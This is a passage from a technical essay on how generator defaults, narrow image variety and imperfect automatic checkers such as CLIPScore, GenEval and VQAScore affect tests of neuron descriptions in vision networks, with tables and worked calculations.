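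The gender defaults depend on the generator and, for GPT-Image-1.5, on which near-synonym the prompt uses. To see how this affects a neuron test, suppose a unit responds to women's faces, with an AUC of 0.98 on images of women and 0.5 on images of men. The table combines Balestrio's percentages with the formula for mixed images.

| Prompt | Women, GPT-Image-1.5 | AUC | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | AUC |
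|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 0.50 | 86.5% | 0.92 |
| an individual | 8.0% | 0.54 | 89.8% | 0.93 |
| a person | 36.2% | 0.67 | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| someone | 72.5% | 0.85 | 99.5% | 0.98 |

The unit is the same in all eight cases and the four descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but the scores range from chance to almost perfect. If the images showed equal numbers of women and men, every prompt would score 0.74. Most published neuron tests use SDXL, which may generate a different default person.

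### Broad descriptions that pass and correct ones that fail

Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, and a program has labelled it "animal". Images of dogs have an AUC of 0.98, and images of other animals have an AUC of 0.5. If 10% of the images generated for "animal" showed dogs, the label would score 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the tester would probably reject it. But if the generator usually draws a dog when asked for an animal, and 90% of the images show one, the label would score 0.93.

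Oikarinen and colleagues found a bias towards narrow descriptions. Default renderings add the opposite error, because they can make overly broad descriptions score well. For the dog unit, "poodle", "dog" and "animal" could all score above 0.9, and the tester couldn't tell from the scores which level of generality is right.

A generator's default image can also give a correct description a low score. For example, a network might be trained on photographs in which nearly every telephone has a corded handset. One of its units might respond to telephones, with an AUC of 0.98 on corded phones and 0.6 on smartphones, which were rare in the training data. If the generator draws only smartphones, the correct description, "telephone", scores 0.6, which is well within the range of scores for random labels.

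### How varied are the images in a CoSy test?

Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images of one class are to each other. The average similarity within an ImageNet class was 0.84 to 0.89 for SDXL, depending on the prompt template, and 0.92 to 0.94 for Stable Cascade. They consider both very high and very low values undesirable, because images of one concept should be related without being copies.

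The prompt template affects how much the images vary. With SDXL, images from the standard close-up template resembled photographs slightly more than those from the plain "photo of [concept]" (0.72 against 0.71), but they were also the most alike (0.89 against 0.84). The standard template gives up a noticeable amount of variety for a tiny gain in resemblance. A close-up also leaves little room for the setting or the viewing distance to vary.

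The CoSy experiments don't include a figure for photographs, so these values are hard to judge. For their 41 concepts, Astolfi and colleagues found an average CLIP similarity of 0.74 among real images of a concept, compared with 0.86 for Flux, 0.88 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-Image-1. Their concepts and prompts differ from CoSy's, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but images from all three generators were clearly less varied than the photographs.

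Kopf and colleagues also tested whether broader concepts produce more varied images. They started with "ladybug" and "pug" and moved through increasingly broad categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from specific to general, until they reached "entity". They generated 50 images for each concept. If a generator covered the full range of each category, the images should become less alike as the concepts get broader, because "animal" includes much more than pugs. Kopf and colleagues found no link between the breadth of a concept and the similarity of its images.

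Two chains of words are a small sample, and CLIP similarity is a crude measure that also reflects style and background. Still, we would expect this result if the generator replaces a broad word with one typical example.

Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, studied far more categories, though with older generators. They made 32 images for each category and used an ImageNet classifier to estimate which specific kind each image showed. Write p(y | x) for the classifier's probability that image x shows kind y, counting only kinds within the category, and p̂(y) for the average of these probabilities over all the images. Their coverage score is

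$$\text{SCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\big)$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If every image shows the same kind of dog, each distribution equals the average and the score is 0. If the images divide evenly among four kinds that the classifier recognises with certainty, the score is log 4, or about 1.39.

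Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored highest of the five generators, at 26% of the maximum, and the others scored 18% to 23%. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 26% corresponds to about 1.5 equally common kinds per category, compared with about five for full coverage. These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because they also fall when the classifier is unsure what an image shows, and it was often unsure. Even for the generator with the highest share, the classifier gave only 35% of its probability to kinds within the requested category.

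One image generator can match prompts about as well as another and still produce less varied images. Human raters preferred unCLIP to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 49.1% of cases when asked which image matched the caption better, but in only 26.8% when asked which set of images was more diverse. A tester who chooses a generator by its adherence score alone can therefore end up with the less varied one.

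Part of the uniformity comes from classifier-free guidance. At each step of removing noise, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them with weights w and 1 − w. At a common setting of w = 7.5, the weights are 7.5 and −6.5, so the generator exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with this caption from images in general. Lowering w adds some variety but makes the images match the caption somewhat less well. When w was lowered to 2.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 57.5% of raters found the images more diverse, but only 25.3% thought they matched the caption better.

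### Why ten seeds don't show coverage

An image generator starts from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. To check whether the seed affects the results, Kopf and colleagues repeated the CoSy test with ten seeds for the output units of six ImageNet classes in ResNet18. The average AUC was 0.9984, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. They take this as evidence that their image generation is reliable and consistent.

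The AUCs have little room to vary because they are all close to 1, the maximum. "Beer bottle", the class with the most varied images, had the lowest AUC (0.992) and the largest standard deviation between seeds (0.0038). Six classes are too few to establish a pattern, but if a description of a hidden unit had an AUC of 0.8, its score could well vary more.

Even perfectly stable scores would be little evidence of coverage, for the same reason that more boat images from one prompt couldn't expose the water unit. If the generator draws only smartphones for "telephone", all ten samples will consist of smartphones, and the scores will agree closely because the images are so alike.

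A formula from survey statistics expresses the same point in numbers. Imagine many different prompts for one concept, each with its own default. Some of the variation in the unit's activation lies between prompts, and the rest lies between images from the same prompt. Let ρ be the share that lies between prompts, which is also the correlation between the activations on two images from one prompt. Then n images from a single prompt contain as much information about the concept as this many independent images:

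$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With n = 50 images and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their activations, the effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6. If the activations have a standard deviation of 2, the usual standard error of the mean is 2 / √50 = 0.28. With 4.6 effective images it is 0.93, more than three times as large. Using ten seeds with 50 images each raises the effective size only to about 4.96, and it can't exceed 1/ρ = 5 however many images are used.

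The value 0.2 is only an illustration. Kopf and colleagues don't report ρ, and a tester can't estimate it by varying the seed alone, because that requires images from several prompts. The CLIP similarity of 0.89 isn't an estimate of ρ either, because it compares the general appearance of the images, whereas ρ depends on the unit. For example, if a unit doesn't respond to colour, a hundred refrigerator images can all be white without that shared colour affecting the test.

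### Do better generators draw more varied images?

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found that this problem grows as generators improve, even though newer ones follow prompts better. They had each of 13 openly available generators make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on real photographs. The table shows six of the generators, along with each classifier's accuracy on new images from the generator that made its training images.

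| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator produced the most useful training images and Qwen-Image the least useful, though the decline wasn't smooth. Generators with higher GenEval scores tended to produce less useful images. Qwen-Image's images are so easy to tell apart that a classifier trained on them labels 97.9% of them correctly, but it mislabels nine out of ten photographs.

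Adamkiewicz and colleagues consider two main causes, unrealistic texture and a lack of variety. To isolate texture, they trained some classifiers on patches of 9 × 9 pixels and others on depth maps, which keep shapes but no surface detail. The gap between generated and real training images was larger for the patches and smaller for the depth maps, so texture is part of the problem.

Some of the damage to texture comes from the autoencoder, which compresses images for the generator and expands them again. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the results fell from 73.0% to about 70%. All three did roughly the same damage, so the autoencoder can't explain why images from Flux are so much less useful than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers report that other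 texture errors grew.

The lack of variety probably explains more of the decline. The study measured variety using coverage and density. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image close by in CLIP's representation, and density counts how many generated images are close to the real ones. Many of the weaker generators had high density and low coverage, so their images cluster around a few typical cases. In the samples printed in the paper, newer generators often place the object in the centre of the picture against a blurred or plain background, which fits this pattern.

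The effect of longer prompts also supports this explanation. In a second experiment, a language model wrote a two- or three-sentence caption for each real training photograph, and the generators were given these captions instead of class names. Coverage and accuracy rose, most of all for the generators that had done badly with class names, while texture hardly improved. If texture had been the main problem, the captions should have helped much less. These captions are a best case, however, because each describes a different real photograph, so the prompts reflect the variety in the training set.

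We can't tell from these accuracies how well a neuron test would work with each generator, because a classifier has to learn the whole class from its training images, whereas the network in a neuron test has already learned from photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs recognise generated images fairly well, which agrees with the high scores that Kopf and colleagues obtained for true class names. Such scores show that individual images are recognisable, but they would be just as high if every image of a class were nearly the same.

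So a better generator should reduce missing concepts and wrongly combined parts, but a tester who switches from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image may get more correct images that cover less of the concept. The study covers only 200 ImageNet classes and open generators released up to 2025, and later ones may differ. There is no strong reason to expect more varied images from the commercial generators, though. Balestrio found narrow defaults for people in two of them, and GPT-Image-1 had the most uniform images in the comparison by Astolfi and colleagues.

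Lowering the guidance isn't enough to fix this. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a low setting of 2.0 to preserve variety, but the images still covered little of the real range.

### Varying the prompt

The generator that hardly varied the colour of its refrigerators could draw coloured ones on request, so a tester can get more variety by asking for it. At ρ = 0.2, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 2.8 independent images for each group of five, so ten prompts with five images each yield about 28, compared with 4.6 for one prompt with 50 images. This assumes that the defaults of the ten prompts are unrelated, and there is no real gain if the same smartphone appears under all ten.

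The requests have to differ from image to image. Astolfi and colleagues asked for variety in general terms in their templates, with phrases like "different angles" or "multiple perspectives", but the images were still more alike than photographs. A generator draws each image separately and has no information about the others, so it can't deliberately make them different. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that repeating captions worsens results. When they used 100 captions per class with five images per caption, results worsened most for the generators that depended most on detailed captions.

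The added words have to vary the kind of object shown. The random camera angles and lighting in LINE's prompts change the view, but they wouldn't turn a smartphone into a telephone with a cord. For a broad description such as "animal", the tester can list kinds of animal and draw each one. A single score for the whole list would depend on which animals it includes, since a list with two breeds of dog among ten animals favours the dog unit more than a list with one. Separate scores for each kind are more useful. The dog unit would score 0.98 for dogs and about 0.5 for lizards, pigeons and horses, which would show the tester that "animal" is too broad.

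Added words can also bring in content that affects the unit's activation, like the wooden floor in the expanded prompt for "two backpacks". Rewording is risky even when it seems to add nothing, since GPT-Image-1.5 drew mostly men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone".

The danger is smaller when the details added to the prompts vary widely. If one refrigerator in ten is red, a unit that detects red responds to a tenth of the images, and the tester can find the cause by comparing scores between prompts. The tester can't make that comparison if the refrigerators in all 50 images have the same default colour. But details added by a language model may follow the same patterns as ordinary captions. If most of its prompts for dogs mention a lawn, the test again measures responses to grass as well as to dogs.

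Some variants will still be missing. *DIMCIM* lists "closed refrigerator" among the requests that generators unexpectedly fail, and Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found that the generators they tested did not recognize the animal name "phalanger". Each new prompt therefore needs its own check of q. A tester also has to think of a variant before asking for it. The photographs that activate the unit most can help, since they would show the telephones with cords. But if all the variants come from those photographs, the test will contain only cases already known to activate the unit, and a description that is too broad will pass again.

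## Can other models check what the images show?

A person can look through 50 images of telephones in a few minutes, but when Kopf and colleagues compared three description methods, they needed up to 900 sets of that size, or 45,000 images. Few researchers will inspect that many by hand, so they need a model to identify what each image shows.

Suppose the prompt is "a red boat on a beach" and the generator draws a blue boat on a beach, with a red umbrella next to it and the sea behind. This image has a binding error, because the umbrella is red instead of the boat. The umbrella and the sea are also unrequested context.

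### Five ways to check one image

The simplest checker uses CLIP to measure the similarity between the prompt and the image, called the CLIPScore, and accepts the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Our image contains a boat, a beach and something red, so it will probably score high. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP can even confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The threshold is also hard to set. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

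An object detector lists the objects it finds, with an outline and a confidence value for each. In GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues keep objects with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 when the prompt specifies a number of objects, because the detector otherwise reports too many. In our image it should find the boat and the umbrella. To check the colour, the program cuts out the boat, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose between phrases such as "a photo of a red boat" and "a photo of a blue boat". With the umbrella gone, CLIP will probably choose blue, and the image will fail the check. The program can't check for the beach, because beaches aren't among the 80 kinds of object the detector covers.

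Question answering is more flexible. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split the prompt into elements and write two questions about each, such as "Is the boat red?" and "What colour is the boat?" for "red". Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the prompt. If "red", "boat", "on" and "beach" have two questions each, our image fails two of the eight and scores 0.75.

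A vision-language model sometimes answers that an image contains no boat and then that the boat is red. Cho and colleagues prevent this by ordering the questions. Their program begins with "Is there a boat?" and "Is there a beach?" If the model answers no to the first, the program skips "Is the boat red?" and "Is the boat on the beach?"

VQAScore, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses a single question about the whole prompt and takes the probability of "yes" as the score:

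$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘a red boat on a beach’?”})$$

Soft-TIFA, the checker that Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2, also uses probabilities, but with a separate question for each part of the prompt. Suppose the probabilities of the right answer are 0.98 for the boat, 0.97 for the beach, 0.95 for their relation and 0.05 for the colour. The ordinary mean is 0.74, which obscures the clear failure on colour. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is 0.46. For a neuron test, rejecting any image that fails an essential question is simpler than using either mean.

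A captioning model describes the image without receiving the prompt, and a program compares the caption with the prompt. *TIT-Score* (2025) uses this approach for long prompts. A caption such as "a blue boat and a red umbrella on a beach" would reveal the wrong colour and the umbrella.

People can do any of these tasks, but their answers depend on what the form asks. Ghosh and colleagues had annotators list every object they recognised before answering questions about number, colour and position. That list would include objects the prompt didn't ask for, such as the umbrella. In GenEval 2, annotators ticked a box for each part of the prompt that the image showed correctly, so their answers would not record the umbrella.

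### How well do the checkers agree with people?

Checkers are usually judged against human ratings. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared several question-answering checkers on three collections of rated images, all using the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings. The CLIPScore values come from earlier publications.

| Checker | GenAI-Bench (9,600 images) | TIFA160 (800 images) | RichHF (955 images) |
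|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Question answering is clearly better than CLIP similarity, and the model that answers the questions matters too. When Ramos and colleagues replaced VQAScore's 2024 model with the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.48 to 0.61 on RichHF. On TIFA160 it fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.66.

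DEPICT differs from the other question-based methods mainly in how it handles negation. Soft-TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph treat "yes" as the right answer to every question, so they penalise a correct image if the prompt is "a boat without water" and the question is "Is there water?" Ramos and colleagues measured the effect using 5,914 photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones. Soft-TIFA picked the correct caption only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. VQAScore picked it 85% of the time, because its single question includes the negation.

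DEPICT answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scores the agreement:

$$\text{agreement} = P_{\text{image}}(\text{yes})\,P_{\text{prompt}}(\text{yes}) + P_{\text{image}}(\text{no})\,P_{\text{prompt}}(\text{no})$$

If the probability of water is 5% based on the image and 2% based on the prompt, the agreement is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. Soft-TIFA would score the same answer 0.05. In a neuron test with only a few prompts, the tester can avoid this problem by writing the questions by hand and noting which answers should be "no".

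The correlations in the table probably overstate how well these checkers would work in a neuron test. They pool images from many prompts, so a checker can score well by ranking images from easy prompts above images from hard ones. In a neuron test, the checker has to separate correct images from failed ones for a single prompt. The same concern applies to GenEval 2, where Kamath and colleagues report that a random correct image outscores a random incorrect one 94.5% of the time with Soft-TIFA, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA.

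*TIT-Score* compares images generated from the same prompt. On 12,832 pairs in which people preferred one image, CLIPScore picked the preferred image 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. This is close to a worst case for CLIP because the prompts are long and its text encoder reads only 77 tokens (word pieces).

In the original GenEval study, the detector-based program agreed with annotators 83% of the time across 1,200 images, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves. CLIPScore reached 80% when Ghosh and colleagues chose the best threshold for each task, and it did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours. Agreement on single objects is weak evidence that a checker would catch errors for a description like "boat", because image generators draw common single objects correctly almost every time, so a checker that accepted every image would also agree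 with people most of the time.

The evidence on captions is older. In the TIFA study, which used 800 images, the best caption-based score had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.60 for TIFA itself. Captioning models have improved since 2023, so the gap may now be smaller.

Checkers often disagree with each other. *JoLT* (2026), which presents a method for generating very large images, compared nine scores for how well images match their prompts. The average correlation between two scores was 0.245, and only variants of the same method correlated strongly with each other. Replacing one checker with another can therefore change which images stay in a neuron test.

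People don't always agree either. When Hu and colleagues had people rate how well an image matched its prompt from 1 to 5, the agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For specific multiple-choice questions about images, it was 0.88. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests whether images meet cultural expectations, found a correlation of only 0.42 between people's overall ratings. The best automatic checker reached 0.31, which is less poor when compared with that 0.42 than with a perfect score. Testers who use human raters should therefore ask narrow questions. They should also publish the rating form, which researchers often don't do. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a survey of 37 papers by Otani, Togashi and colleagues, found that many relied only on automatic measures or described their human evaluations poorly.

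### A checker can become outdated

An agreement rate applies only to the generators that made the images in the study. GenEval scores newer generators too low. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. The table shows their full results for the original prompts, with older generators towards the top.

| Generator | Correct according to people | Correct according to GenEval | Difference |
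|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43% | 45% | +2 |
| SDXL | 57% | 54% | −3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75% | 70% | −5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77% | 70% | −7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73% | 63% | −10 |
| Bagel | 88% | 79% | −9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 81% | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93% | 75% | −18 |

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because the judge stayed the same while the images changed. Some of GenEval's fixed rules also reject good images. In a correct image of "a suitcase under a table", the outlines of the two objects overlap, so the program is likely to count their position as wrong.

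GenEval rejects about 25% of Gemini's images and people reject about 7%, so people must accept at least seven in ten of the images GenEval rejects. In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving adherence to prompts, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 (84%) correct. GPT-5.5 may be wrong about some of these, but its judgments fit the human data.

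A small difference in the table doesn't show that the judge was reliable for individual images, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images can cancel out in a generator's average. In the original study, GenEval disagreed with annotators on 17% of images from sources of that period. Both kinds of error harm a neuron test, since wrongly accepted images stay in the set and wrongly rejected ones are lost.

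Checking images by question answering can become outdated too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With each model, the scores matched human judgments well for image generators older than the model, and less and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because simple questions about single parts are easier to answer for unfamiliar images. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period. A tester who changes the generator should therefore compare the checker's results with human judgments again.

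### Which checker finds which error?

A checker can agree closely with people about whether an image matches its prompt and still miss an error that matters to the unit.

| Error | CLIP similarity | Object detector | Questions based on the prompt | Free captions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misdrawn concept | Often finds it for common objects | Finds it if the object is on its list | Usually find it | Often reveal it | Usually find it |
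| Unrequested context | Doesn't identify it | Finds only objects on its list | Miss it | Reveal some of it | Find it if they list everything |
| Wrongly combined parts | Weak | Finds wrong colours and simple positions | Find many cases | Reveal some cases | Usually find it |
| Stereotyped rendering | Only by comparing images with each other | Only through object counts across images | Only by comparing answers about details across images | Only by comparing captions across images | Find it if they view the images together |

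CLIP's weakness with combinations is clearest on Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a checker has to match them all correctly. Lin and colleagues report that people solve 85.5% of the puzzles and CLIPScore solves 7.8%, less than the 16.7% expected from guessing. VQAScore solved 75.5% in more recent tests by Ramos and colleagues. Asking a vision-language model questions is therefore a much better way to check descriptions such as "red car", though these models also make mistakes. Marjit and colleagues show that even EvalMuse, a checker trained on human ratings of 40,000 images, has trouble with negation and counting in some cases.

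Question answering misses context that the prompt didn't request, because Cho and colleagues require the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. This is sensible for measuring prompt adherence, but questions about a red boat on a beach won't detect the sea. The tester can add "Is there water?", but only after thinking of water. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which studies the habits of image generators, a vision-language model answers the same four yes-or-no questions about visual style for every image, whatever the prompt was. A neuron test could do the same for common context such as grass, water, sky and people.

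Captions can reveal additions that the tester didn't expect, but they also leave things out. Hu and colleagues warn that a captioning model may omit the most important part of an image and describe only "a field of grass with trees in the background". With boats, the model is more likely to omit the background, giving a caption that includes the boat but not the sea, because seas behind boats are so ordinary. Captions also sometimes include objects that aren't in the image, such as oars in an empty boat.

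A sensible check combines captions with questions. The tester first captions a sample of images and lists everything in the captions that the prompt didn't mention. A vision-language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each item for every generated image and a sample of control images. Any item that is much more common in one set than the other could be affecting the score.

To find a stereotyped rendering, the tester has to compare the images with each other. One measure for this, which *T-DIG* (2026) uses to test methods for varying images, is the Vendi score. It estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains:

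$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all n images, with every entry divided by n. For 50 images, the score is 1 if all are identical and 50 if every pair has a similarity of 0. If every pair had the average CLIP similarity that Kopf and colleagues measured for SDXL, the score would be about 2.1 for the close-up prompt (0.89) and 2.8 for the plain prompt (0.84). It would be 4.8 at a similarity of 0.74, the average that Astolfi and colleagues found for real photographs of a concept. Because even varied photographs score low, the measure is useful for comparing sets of the same size, but not for deciding whether one set is varied enough.

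The similarities also depend on what the model represents. *T-DIG* therefore includes a version that measures variation in one named aspect, such as lighting or pose. For refrigerators, a tester could tabulate the answers to "What colour is the refrigerator?"

### What does filtering achieve?

Once a checker has marked the images, the obvious step is to discard the failures. Suppose that 60 of 100 images are correct (q = 0.6), and that the checker passes 90% of the correct images and 20% of the wrong ones. It then passes 54 correct images and 8 wrong ones, so 54 / 62 = 87% of the filtered set is correct. In general, if the checker passes a share s of the correct images and a share f of the wrong ones,

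$$q_{\text{after}} = \frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)\,f}$$

For the harpsichord unit, with an AUC of 0.98 on correct images and 0.5 on failed ones, filtering raises the expected score from 0.79 to 0.92. The same checker does much less for concepts that the generator usually gets wrong:

| Correct before filtering (q) | Share that passes | Correct after filtering | Images needed for 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
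| 0.9 | 83% | 98% | about 60 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 87% | about 81 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 53% | about 147 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 19% | about 213 |

In the last row, four fifths of the images that pass are still wrong, and the correct description would score only 0.59. The share that passes is also a poor estimate of q. It is nearly right at q = 0.6, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel, but at q = 0.05 it is nearly five times q.

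The wrong images that pass will often resemble what the prompt asked for. A checker looking for a harpsichord is more likely to accept a grand piano than a bicycle. Filtering may therefore fail to remove the images that most help a wrong description pass the test.

### Cleaner sets can be narrower

Checkers tend to accept typical images more readily than unusual ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval's detector has trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind, and that the colour check can fail for objects with holes. A CLIPScore threshold that suits photographs will not work the same way on pixel art. So a filter can remove correct images because their style or angle is unusual.

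Suppose a tester has varied the prompts for "telephone" and has 50 images of smartphones and 50 of corded phones, all correct. The checker passes 48 of the smartphones but only 24 of the corded phones, so the share of corded phones falls from a half to a third. For the telephone unit that scores 0.98 on corded phones and 0.6 on smartphones, the AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.73. The filter has removed only correct images, which lowers a correct description's score and reduces the variety gained by varying the prompts.

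To catch this, the tester needs to look at some of both the rejected and the accepted images. Comparing the variety of the two sets can also help, but removing wrong images usually reduces variety too, so a drop alone doesn't show that the filter is biased. If the tester has planned the variants, it is better to calculate the pass rate for each one and keep equal numbers of each, generating more images of corded phones if necessary.

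Some descriptions will have too few passing images whatever filter the tester uses. Generating images until 50 pass is a poor solution, because at q = 0.05 most of those 50 would still be wrong. Giving the description a score of 0.5 would penalize it for the generator's failure. Dropping it from the average would favor any description method that produces vague, undrawable phrases for the units it can't describe, because only its successes would be counted.

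The tester should therefore set a minimum before measuring any activations, for example that at least 30 of 200 images pass and that people judge most of a sample of the passing images correct. A description that falls short counts as untested with generated images, and the tester reports how many such descriptions each description method produced. If one method has two untested descriptions out of 50 and another has 20, their average scores cover very different sets of units. A fair comparison would use only the units for which both methods have testable descriptions, and would test the others on photographs.

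## When is checking one model with another circular?

A generator could draw a grand piano for "harpsichord" because many of the web photographs it learned from had the wrong caption. A vision-language model that learned from the same photographs would then confirm that the image shows a harpsichord, because it had learned the same mistake.

A check is circular to the extent that the checker misses the errors it is supposed to find. Using one model twice doesn't always cause this, since a model that often draws a boat in the wrong colour may still recognise the colour in the picture. Even models from different companies can share an error if they were trained on similar data.

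An example shows why a shared error is hard to notice. A generator draws 100 images for "harpsichord", and 30 are wrong. Two checkers each accept all 70 correct images. One makes errors independently of the generator and catches 24 of the wrong images. The other tends to make the same errors as the generator and catches only 6. The last row gives the expected AUC for a harpsichord unit that scores 0.98 on correct images and 0.5 on wrong ones.

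| | Independent checker | Checker with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images caught | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Images that pass | 76 | 94 |
| Wrong images among those that pass | 6 (8%) | 24 (26%) |
| AUC of the correct description | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Without any filter, the AUC would be 0.84, so the second checker barely helps. It marks 94% of the images as correct, while the better checker marks 76%. A tester with no human labels would probably prefer the second checker because its figure is higher.

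Tests of neuron descriptions can become circular in three ways. The same generator may help find a description and then help score it. An image-text model such as CLIP may be part of the generator, the labelling method and the checker. Or one vision-language model may propose a description, write the prompts that test it and interpret the results.

### A search and a score that share a generator

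LINE uses SDXL images to search for descriptions, and CoSy uses SDXL images to score them. If SDXL puts mirrors in its pictures of weightlifting and a unit responds to mirrors, the search will favour "weightlifting", and CoSy will confirm that description because its test images also contain mirrors.

Zaigrajew and colleagues examined this problem by running LINE with FLUX.1-dev while CoSy still used SDXL. The table gives averages over six networks, with 100 units in each. The best rival is the method with the highest average on that measure.

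| | LINE with SDXL | LINE with FLUX.1-dev | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| Correlation on photographs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

The drop is small, but both AUC and MAD fell on all six networks. If changing the generator made no difference and the networks varied independently, all six would move in the same direction about once in 32 times. The correlation, which uses no generated images, rose on three networks and fell on three.

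FLUX doesn't seem to be a worse generator for the search. On 100 units of one network, the best descriptions found with FLUX activated the units slightly more than those found with SDXL, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The FLUX descriptions apparently did worse only when SDXL generated the images from them. We would expect this if each search had partly adapted to the quirks of its own generator.

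LINE's lead over the best rival shrank from 0.11 to 0.09 in AUC and from 0.97 to 0.67 in MAD, so nearly a third of the lead in MAD depended on the shared generator. On a ResNet18 trained on scenes, LINE's MAD fell from 3.77 to 3.51, below CLIP-Dissect's 3.63. LINE stayed ahead on MAD for the other five networks and on AUC for all six. The shared generator therefore exaggerates LINE's advantage but doesn't account for most of it.

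Changing the generator can expose only the biases that differ between SDXL and FLUX. If both models share a bias, such as putting boats on water, the score of 0.93 may still be too high.

The stable correlation is harder to interpret. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude from it that the choice of generator matters only when the evaluation uses the same generator. But they also report that AUC and MAD correlate only weakly with this measure, so the FLUX descriptions could be slightly worse in a way that lowers AUC without changing the correlation. A large loss of quality would probably have lowered the correlation, because the measure separates LINE (0.047) from CLIP-Dissect (0.024).

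Scoring both sets of descriptions with FLUX as well would help settle the question. If the matching generator explains the gap, the FLUX descriptions should score higher when FLUX is used for scoring. If the SDXL descriptions still scored higher, they would probably be better.

### CLIP in the generator, the labels and the check

The correlation on photographs doesn't use SDXL, but it relies on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. One test can use models of this type at several points.

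| Where | What the model does |
|---|---|
| SDXL | CLIP-type text encoders turn the prompt into vectors |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP compares the unit's top photographs with a list of words |
| CoSy's check of its images | CLIP compares generated images with photographs |
| The tested network | In some studies, the units belong to CLIP itself |

For example, suppose CLIP confuses harpsichords with grand pianos. CLIP-Dissect may then label a piano unit "harpsichord". SDXL, whose text encoders were trained in a similar way, may draw a grand piano for that word, and the drawing will activate the unit. If the tester then uses CLIP to compare the drawing with photographs of harpsichords, the similarity will be high, so the wrong label will pass both checks.

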